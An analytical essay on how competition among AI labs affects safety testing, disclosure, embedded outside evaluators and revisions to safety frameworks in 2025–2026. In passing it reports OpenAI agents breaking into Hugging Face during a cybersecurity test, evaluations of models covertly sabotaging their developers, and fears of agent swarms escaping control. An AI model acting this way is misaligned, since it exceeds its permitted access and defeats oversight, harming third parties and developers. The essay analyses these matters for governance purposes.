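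OpenAI may not have needed to repeat all of the work, because GPT-4 was a large step beyond earlier models and some later releases differed less from models it had already tested. The six months spent testing GPT-4 is also a single case and may have been unusually long. A typical testing time for 2023 or 2024 would be a fairer baseline, but the reports don't give one.

Automation is a weaker answer to two other complaints. The first was that OpenAI had tested checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model, while it was still developing the final one. A former technical employee called this bad practice, and OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. The second complaint concerned fine-tuning, in which testers train a model further on a dangerous task to see what a determined user could get it to do. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini mentioned such a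 result only for the older GPT-4o. Either OpenAI hadn't run this test on newer models, which faster software wouldn't explain, or it had run the test and not published the results.

The evidence that OpenAI shortened its tests in 2025 is strong, and competition is probably part of the reason. It is less clear how much worse the tests became.

### A late card and a missing one

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, it advertised the model's lead on common benchmarks but did not publish a model card. Critics said the omission broke promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

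Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, about three weeks after it released the model. In the card, the company said it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after making the series generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. It did not mention Google's own safety framework, and Dataconomy (2025) reported that two AI policy experts, Peter Wildeford and Thomas Woodside, were disappointed by how little the card contained.

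In its defence, Google said it writes full reports only for models that have moved beyond the experimental stage. But Google decides when a model leaves that stage, and an experimental model can still have many users. Fortune reported that Google had already said it would make Gemini 2.5 Pro widely available to American college students. When Google later updated the model card, it renamed the "Preview" version "Experimental" to distinguish it from a newer version.

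The fuller technical report, which the Chinese site 52nlp reproduced as *gemini v2.5技术报告英中对照版* (2025), states that Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for dangerous capabilities in four areas, including weapons and cybersecurity, and that the model did not reach the critical level in any of them. This result doesn't by itself show that Google finished the tests before the March release, but the clearest failure is that it told the public late. No insider has publicly connected the delay to a competitor, and a company policy about experimental models explains it reasonably well. Competition may be one reason to have such a policy, because the policy lets a lab release a model before the paperwork is ready.

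xAI went further in July 2025 and released Grok 4 with no system card at all, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that Google and OpenAI had problems of their own but at least assessed their models before release and documented what they found, whereas xAI did not. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, called it "false" that the company had done no tests for dangerous capabilities, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. An anonymous researcher who tried the model concluded that it had no meaningful safety guardrails.

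Marks worked for a competitor and Hendrycks for xAI, and without published results, outsiders couldn't check what either of them said. There is a fairly good case that competition wasn't the reason xAI's system card was missing. Writing up tests takes little time compared with running them, so competitive pressure explains a late card better than a missing one. Showing that competition reduced xAI's disclosure would also require evidence that xAI used to disclose more. Managers who didn't think system cards were worthwhile could have made the same choice without any competitors.

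### What labs publish in late 2026

The leading labs don't seem to publish how long they spent testing their late-2026 models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether testing time has shrunk further since 2025, when testers said it lasted days, or has gone back up to weeks.

The labs' publications about their models are easier to judge, and there are a lot more of them. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 included an estimate that progress had sped up at least 1.5-fold. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists cards even for small open models such as EmbeddingGemma. But the entries for these models give the date of the latest update, which doesn't show whether a card was ready when the model came out.

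Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports that aren't tied to a launch, including a 186-page report from August 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that he had been sceptical of these reports at first but changed his mind because the company was revealing a lot that it didn't have to. One seriously embarrassing disclosure was that the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate its answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low. A lab that wanted only to protect its position would have had good reason to omit these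 disclosures, especially two months before filing to sell shares.

In 2025 OpenAI ran its internal safety evaluations on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic evaluated OpenAI's models in return, and both companies published the results. This is evidence that rivals can cooperate on safety testing, though the stakes were fairly low. The OpenAI models in the comparison were already in use in ChatGPT, so a bad result couldn't have delayed their release.

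### What outside evaluators may see and say

The largest change in 2026 was how much outsiders could examine. In March METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. From mid-August to late October, Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview employees for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In October Anthropic also gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and much the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams.

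In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said its reason was that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of that information could help malicious users, and some is commercially sensitive. OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors with narrower tasks.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may publish |
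|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices, with employee-like access | Its findings, without approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute them publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, over four months with a team of six | Two reports, after redactions of confidential information |
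| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, after redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | Its findings, except results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Some findings; its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

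The best-documented case of competition limiting disclosure came from the first study at Anthropic, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

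Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. A lab with no competitors would have neither reason to redact. It is impossible to judge which reason mattered more without the redacted evidence.

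Even so, the public learned more than it would have without METR. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's 186-page public risk report had, overall, understated the acceleration, leaving readers with the wrong impression on a central point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds. Competition seems to have limited how much disclosure rose at Anthropic, but not to have reduced it.

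OpenAI's programme is harder to assess because Sam Altman had promised more. On 12 September, after Anthropic pledged to embed evaluators, he said OpenAI would give outsiders "employee-like access" too. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If Apollo's team is approached by employees OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, it must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

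Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article quotes come from the assessors' own announcements. The access is still substantial. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that it can include source code, training data and unreleased models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the deal.

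Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it, including about rushed testing, unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The public learned from employees that GPT-4o's tests had lasted a single week. Apollo could publish a similar account only with OpenAI's confirmation or a supporting document, though it could report that OpenAI had refused to confirm something.

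Fear of competitors probably explains some of these limits. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* cites a Reuters report that both labs had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they worried about trade secrets. But a company that wanted to avoid embarrassment would ask for much the same control. OpenAI has agreed not to ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If Apollo describes the redactions clearly, this agreement should help to distinguish the two motives.

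Competition also seems to have increased disclosure. OpenAI made its pledge in response to Anthropic's, much as players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment tended to match their opponents' moves. Competition wasn't the only cause, because there were other pressures that month, including public alarm about the Hugging Face break-in and a White House accord in which companies agreed to independent assessments. OpenAI's pledge was also weaker than Anthropic's. Still, a lab that discloses more can make a competitor look secretive, which gives the competitor a reason to disclose more too.

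### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate. The investigators spent six days on site over three visits. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than people.

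In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that puts growth and rapid model development ahead of safety. These claims are so far unproven.

The public evidence doesn't establish that competition caused the break-in. It happened during a test, so competition could have contributed by leading OpenAI to hurry the test's safeguards, but nobody appears to have produced a document showing that it did. OpenAI may instead not have known how to prevent the break-in. One of the investigators acknowledged afterwards that there are no good methods for overseeing many AI agents that work together, so a lab with plenty of time might have failed for the same reason. If the lawsuit goes ahead, it could make internal schedules and messages public, as Musk's did for OpenAI's early years.

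### How to measure the effect of competition

A few well-known episodes can't show how competition affects testing in general, because reporters hear about the tests that went badly. A better approach would be to record the testing time of every major model and compare it with how close the lab's rivals were. In simple form:

$$\text{testing days} = a + b \times \text{lead} + c \times \text{novelty} + d \times \text{automation}$$

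The constant *a* differs for each lab, since some labs are more careful than others whatever their rivals do. The lead is the lab's margin over its nearest rival on an independent benchmark index. Novelty is how far the model advances beyond the lab's previous one, and automation is the share of the tests that software runs. If competition shortens testing, *b* should be positive. For example, a lab that tests for 30 days when it is five points ahead and for 10 days when it is level would test for four fewer days for each point of lead it lost.

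Researchers should count testing time from the day testers get the version that the lab will release, or one close enough that nobody disputes the difference. They should stop counting when the lab first puts the model to real use, which may be inside the company, well before customers see it. They should measure the lab's lead on the day testing began. Suppose a lab starts five points ahead and tests for 60 days while a rival catches up. If researchers measured the lead on release day, they would record a 60-day test with no lead, and they might conclude that close competition makes labs test for longer.

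Measuring testing only in days would reward slow testing, so labs would also have to report the expert hours and compute used for the tests. The simplest measure of disclosure is the number of days between a model's release and the publication of its system card, along with a list of any usual tests the lab skipped.

Five labs that each released six major models a year would provide only 30 cases annually, which is few for an equation with eight unknowns. When a rival unexpectedly releases a stronger model, as Google did before OpenAI's "code red", researchers could also compare the tests a lab had planned the week before with the tests it ran. They would need internal schedules, which evaluators with employee-like access could probably see. At OpenAI, the nearest opportunity may be a second assessment that Transluce hopes to make in early 2027, which is due to cover how test results influence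 release decisions. Disclosing how many days a developer spent testing a model would help competitors very little once the model is public, so Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions would hardly apply.

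## Do labs keep their safety commitments when rivals press ahead?

A safety framework is a set of rules that a lab publishes before it has a dangerous model. The lab names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, promises to test for them, and describes the safeguards it must have before it trains or releases a model that has them. One capability Anthropic names is being able to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. The safeguards include filters on the model's answers and protection against theft of the model.

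A lab with a finished model and a rival about to launch has strong reasons to decide its safeguards are good enough. A safety framework is meant to settle which safeguards are needed earlier, when the lab has less to lose by being cautious. But the executives who make the promise can also change it, which is the commitment problem Milgrom and Roberts described. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but a developer may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Labs therefore keep to the original text mainly because departing from it would embarrass them and might drive away employees who joined because of it.

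### What the labs rewrote

Between February 2025 and February 2026, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all revised their frameworks so that some of their precautions depend on what other developers do.

| Lab | Earlier rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put development or deployment on hold, or add other protections, if a model nears a threshold before safeguards are ready | February 2025: adopting the protections may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
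| OpenAI | December 2023: release only models whose risk is "medium" or lower once safeguards are in place | April 2025: may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause if the required safeguards can't be ready in time | February 2026: follow the strictest measures only if rivals do too, or if Anthropic is clearly ahead |

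Before loosening anything under its new clause, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions narrow the clause, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. Google DeepMind's clause is vaguer and names no particular event that would release the company from its protections. The company presents those protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if every relevant developer adopted them.

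Anthropic had promised the most of any lab. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, traces the company's promise to pause through every version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* before 2026. In March 2025, the policy still allowed Anthropic to deploy a model only if it was well below the danger thresholds or had the required safeguards. But if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, provided that it publicly acknowledged the overall risk.

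Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from a more demanding list of measures for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Firstpost reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

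This is more direct evidence that competition weakens safety practice than the cases of rushed testing, because the companies name other developers as a reason in their own documents. Anthropic also cited the lack of federal regulation, and it had found fixed lists of controls too rigid for models not yet built. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* presented the change as a response to rivals, but Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers stop and careless ones set the pace, "has not yet arisen". If that is right, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, competition had not yet forced it to choose between pausing and keeping up.

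### Moving the threshold

A lab can also loosen a framework by changing what counts as dangerous, or whom its safeguards have to stop. In May 2025, eight days before launching Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, Anthropic decided that those protections didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees capable of stealing one added little to that risk.

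Anthropic has revised its threshold for AI that automates AI research more than once. In February 2026 the threshold was a model that could compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July, in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a lab's models could cross it in either of two ways:

- They could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
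- Progress could be twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI. AI would have to be a plausible main cause, and the trend would have to point to still faster progress.

Under the July wording, Anthropic would not cross the threshold if AI greatly sped up its research but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace level. This makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway acceleration, and Anthropic admits that it has found the threshold hard to define. But the timing is suspicious because, three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its own definition. The revision may have been meant to clarify the rule or to give Anthropic more leeway before the rule applied, and the new wording does little to show which.

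Some revisions made the policy stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports.

The automated-research threshold could soon show how the new policy works. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reports that in early November Anthropic said its current models hadn't yet crossed it. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of the policy, according to a summary in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). If Anthropic crosses the threshold, it doesn't automatically have to stop, but it plans to keep logs of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour, strengthen security and publish reports for outside review.

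### When Anthropic would still stop

Anthropic kept some commitments to delay and listed them in an appendix about competitors. The last row of the table follows from what that appendix omits.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no rival will soon have one | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
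| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed the rivals' protections, and delay until it can |
| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A rival is close behind and careless, or the evidence about it is unclear | No commitment to delay |

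Anthropic has since added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. That leaves the decision to managers who will be under pressure when they make it, which a framework was supposed to avoid.

The bottom row is also the most dangerous situation in the race models, where a leader with a careless rival close behind gives up the most safety. So a promise that depends on rivals' behavior gives the public the least protection in this situation. The clauses could also trigger one another. If one lab loosens its safeguards because of a careless rival, its own release may give the next lab a reason to do the same, although OpenAI's pledge to stay stricter than the rival would slow this down.

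In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for openly withdrawing a promise it wasn't ready to keep, but he thought people had relied on that promise when they made important decisions. In a follow-up, he called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". His criticism matters in practice because any later agreement between labs will require rivals to believe what Anthropic promises.

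A lab may at least be more likely to keep a modest promise. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes safety goals with dates and grades itself on them. One goal was to build an internal method for bypassing its biological and chemical weapons filters that worked at least as well as the attempts of all the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists it as completed in October 2026, almost three months early. This suggests that public deadlines can lead labs to finish safety work, but the goal didn't require Anthropic to hold back a model while a rival released one.

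### Does it help if one lab stops?

Anthropic argues that if only the careful developers stop, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and those that stopped will lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Whether that is a good reason to continue depends on how close and how careless the rivals are.

Suppose a careful lab's next model carries a 10% risk of catastrophe if the lab finishes it now, and 2% if the lab takes another year. A careless rival's model carries a 20% risk. If only the lab that gets there first matters, and *q* is the probability that the rival gets there during that year, the risk from waiting is

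$$20\% \times q + 2\% \times (1-q)$$

This is under 10% if *q* is below about 44%. A careful lab with a long lead should therefore wait, while one whose rival is a few weeks behind might reasonably go on.

Now suppose that the rival will finish its model whatever the careful lab does, and that each model could independently cause a catastrophe. The probability of at least one catastrophe is 28% if the careful lab goes ahead and about 22% if it waits, so waiting helps in this case even though the rival doesn't wait.

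Both kinds of danger seem to exist. If a careless lab has already released a model that will help anyone build a weapon, a second lab's filters will stop few determined people, and OpenAI's clause makes some sense. A model escaping its developer's control is different, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make a lab's own model safer. A framework that treated these dangers separately could allow weaker misuse filters after a rival's release without also allowing weaker control over the lab's own systems.

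### What restraint has cost

Labs have held models back, but what they do when a delay costs little is weak evidence of what they would do when it costs a lot. Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of the possible cost. It grew by about 47% in the third quarter of 2026, to about $17 billion. If all of that growth came from better models, and a month's delay pushed it back by a month, Anthropic would lose roughly $700 million in revenue for each month it stayed behind schedule. The cost could be lower, since existing models also win customers, or higher if customers left for a rival.

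Google was cautious about releasing chatbots until a rival had a popular one. In 2021 it declined to release Noam Shazeer's chatbot, partly because false or offensive answers could damage its reputation. No rival had a popular alternative, so Google seemed to lose little by waiting. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks later. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error, and Alphabet lost around $100 billion of its market value in a day. The risk of false answers remained, but Google now had more to lose by waiting, and it opened Bard to the public the next month.

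Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022, but held it back for more safety testing and to avoid starting a race. OpenAI then took most of the consumer market. In hindsight the delay was expensive, though Anthropic couldn't have known how large the market would be. Dario Amodei claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The 2022 delay is probably the best evidence for this claim.

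Anthropic also says in its prospectus that it delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. The claim deserves some weight because a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors. A delay of several months would have been a serious sacrifice, but a few weeks spent on security work that Anthropic needed anyway would show little restraint.

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but declined to release it to the public because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. Such announcements advertise how powerful a company's models are, so they can look like business strategy to sceptics quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The decision reduced the chance that criminals would use Mythos. But a lab short of chips can sell the same computing power to customers of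 its other models, so holding one model back may cost it less than the sales it loses on that model. The lab can also keep using the model internally, so a limited release may protect the public from misuse without slowing the race to better models.

OpenAI made a different kind of sacrifice after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It paused reinforcement learning, slowed other development and stopped work on its next model, Astra, according to *AI Pacing Agreements* by the law firm Holland & Knight. This was probably a bigger sacrifice per week than a limited release, because it held up the research itself. The pause can't have lasted very long if the model was GPT-6 Astra, which was setting benchmark records by September. OpenAI also acted only after an accident, when continuing would have been hard to defend, whereas a safety framework is supposed to make a lab stop before one.

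### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

Labs that are afraid to slow down alone could slow down together, as Anthropic proposed in June 2026. The company thought a worldwide slowdown would probably be good but warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) named Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the signatories.

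Amodei went further on 12 September in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that labs must slow down now, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the break-in at Hugging Face showed what badly controlled agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

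1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this alone.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may improve unchecked. This depends on Anthropic's rivals, and partly on government support.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China, as far as they can verify it.

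Under this plan, labs would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough for researchers to learn from their failures. He wrote that coordination would give labs this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

The step Anthropic took alone can expose broken promises, but it doesn't limit the company's speed. METR found that Anthropic was still accelerating in the weeks after the essay. That is consistent with the plan, since Amodei made slower progress conditional on others, but the essay is so far weak evidence that Anthropic will give anything up.

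### How rivals and governments answered

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, but their replies differed in substance. Sam Altman promised outside evaluators at OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", while Demis Hassabis agreed with the direction but thought the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also said research was unlikely to slow, but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Doing so would make limited releases like Mythos more common without changing the race inside the labs.

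President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies did sign an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, with regular meetings on standards but no new legal requirements.

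In November Amodei proposed principles for a law, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Unlike a promise, a law also covers labs that refuse to cooperate. He wrote that Anthropic had begun to follow the principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise those steps over time.

Anthropic would gain from some of these rules, which makes critics suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but argued that the company winning the race should not set its pace. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that costly rules would crush smaller competitors. Who benefits depends a great deal on the rule. A cap that froze every lab at its present size would protect the leaders, while a limit on self-improving AI would first restrict the lab closest to building it,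 and Anthropic says it could soon be that lab.

### Why the labs can't simply agree

American competition law makes it risky for labs to agree on how fast to develop AI. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agree to produce less and the agreement has no other purpose, courts condemn it without weighing its benefits. If the limit is part of a legitimate joint project, courts weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that courts could apply the stricter rule to a pacing agreement, whatever its motive. In a 1978 case it cites, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work, and the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification.

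Labs have legally safer options. They can fund safety research together while each sets its own timetable, and a law on research joint ventures partially protects such projects. Each lab can also decide alone to match its rivals' safeguards, as Anthropic says it will. But neither option lets labs agree on a maximum pace of development, which a lab afraid of being overtaken would want.

Amodei therefore asked for government mediation or a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. They have reason to worry, since labs that meet to discuss slowing down could easily end up discussing prices or customers. A law that set the same limit for every lab would avoid most of the problem, because the labs would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could adopt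 such rules before it has an agreement with China. It argues that this would slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable.

### How anyone would know

Labs also need to know whether their rivals are keeping to a limit, and some limits are much easier to check than others. Holland & Knight lists three things labs could restrict: the compute used for training, how they structure training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Inspectors can check compute by counting chips and measuring electricity, at least at known data centres. They need access to a lab's code and records to check how it structures a run. A limit on AI's role in research would be the hardest to enforce, because almost every researcher already uses AI to write code, and someone would have to decide how much of that help to allow.

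Evaluators inside the labs could do some of this. Amodei wrote that they can check practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so in principle it could confirm to each that the other was keeping a promise, without revealing secrets. But its agreement with OpenAI covers only one training run, and an arrangement between those two companies would do little to reassure either about Google, SpaceXAI or developers in China.

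Anthropic promises to match its rivals' caution only when it has strong evidence that all of them are being careful, so one secretive competitor is enough to release it from that promise.
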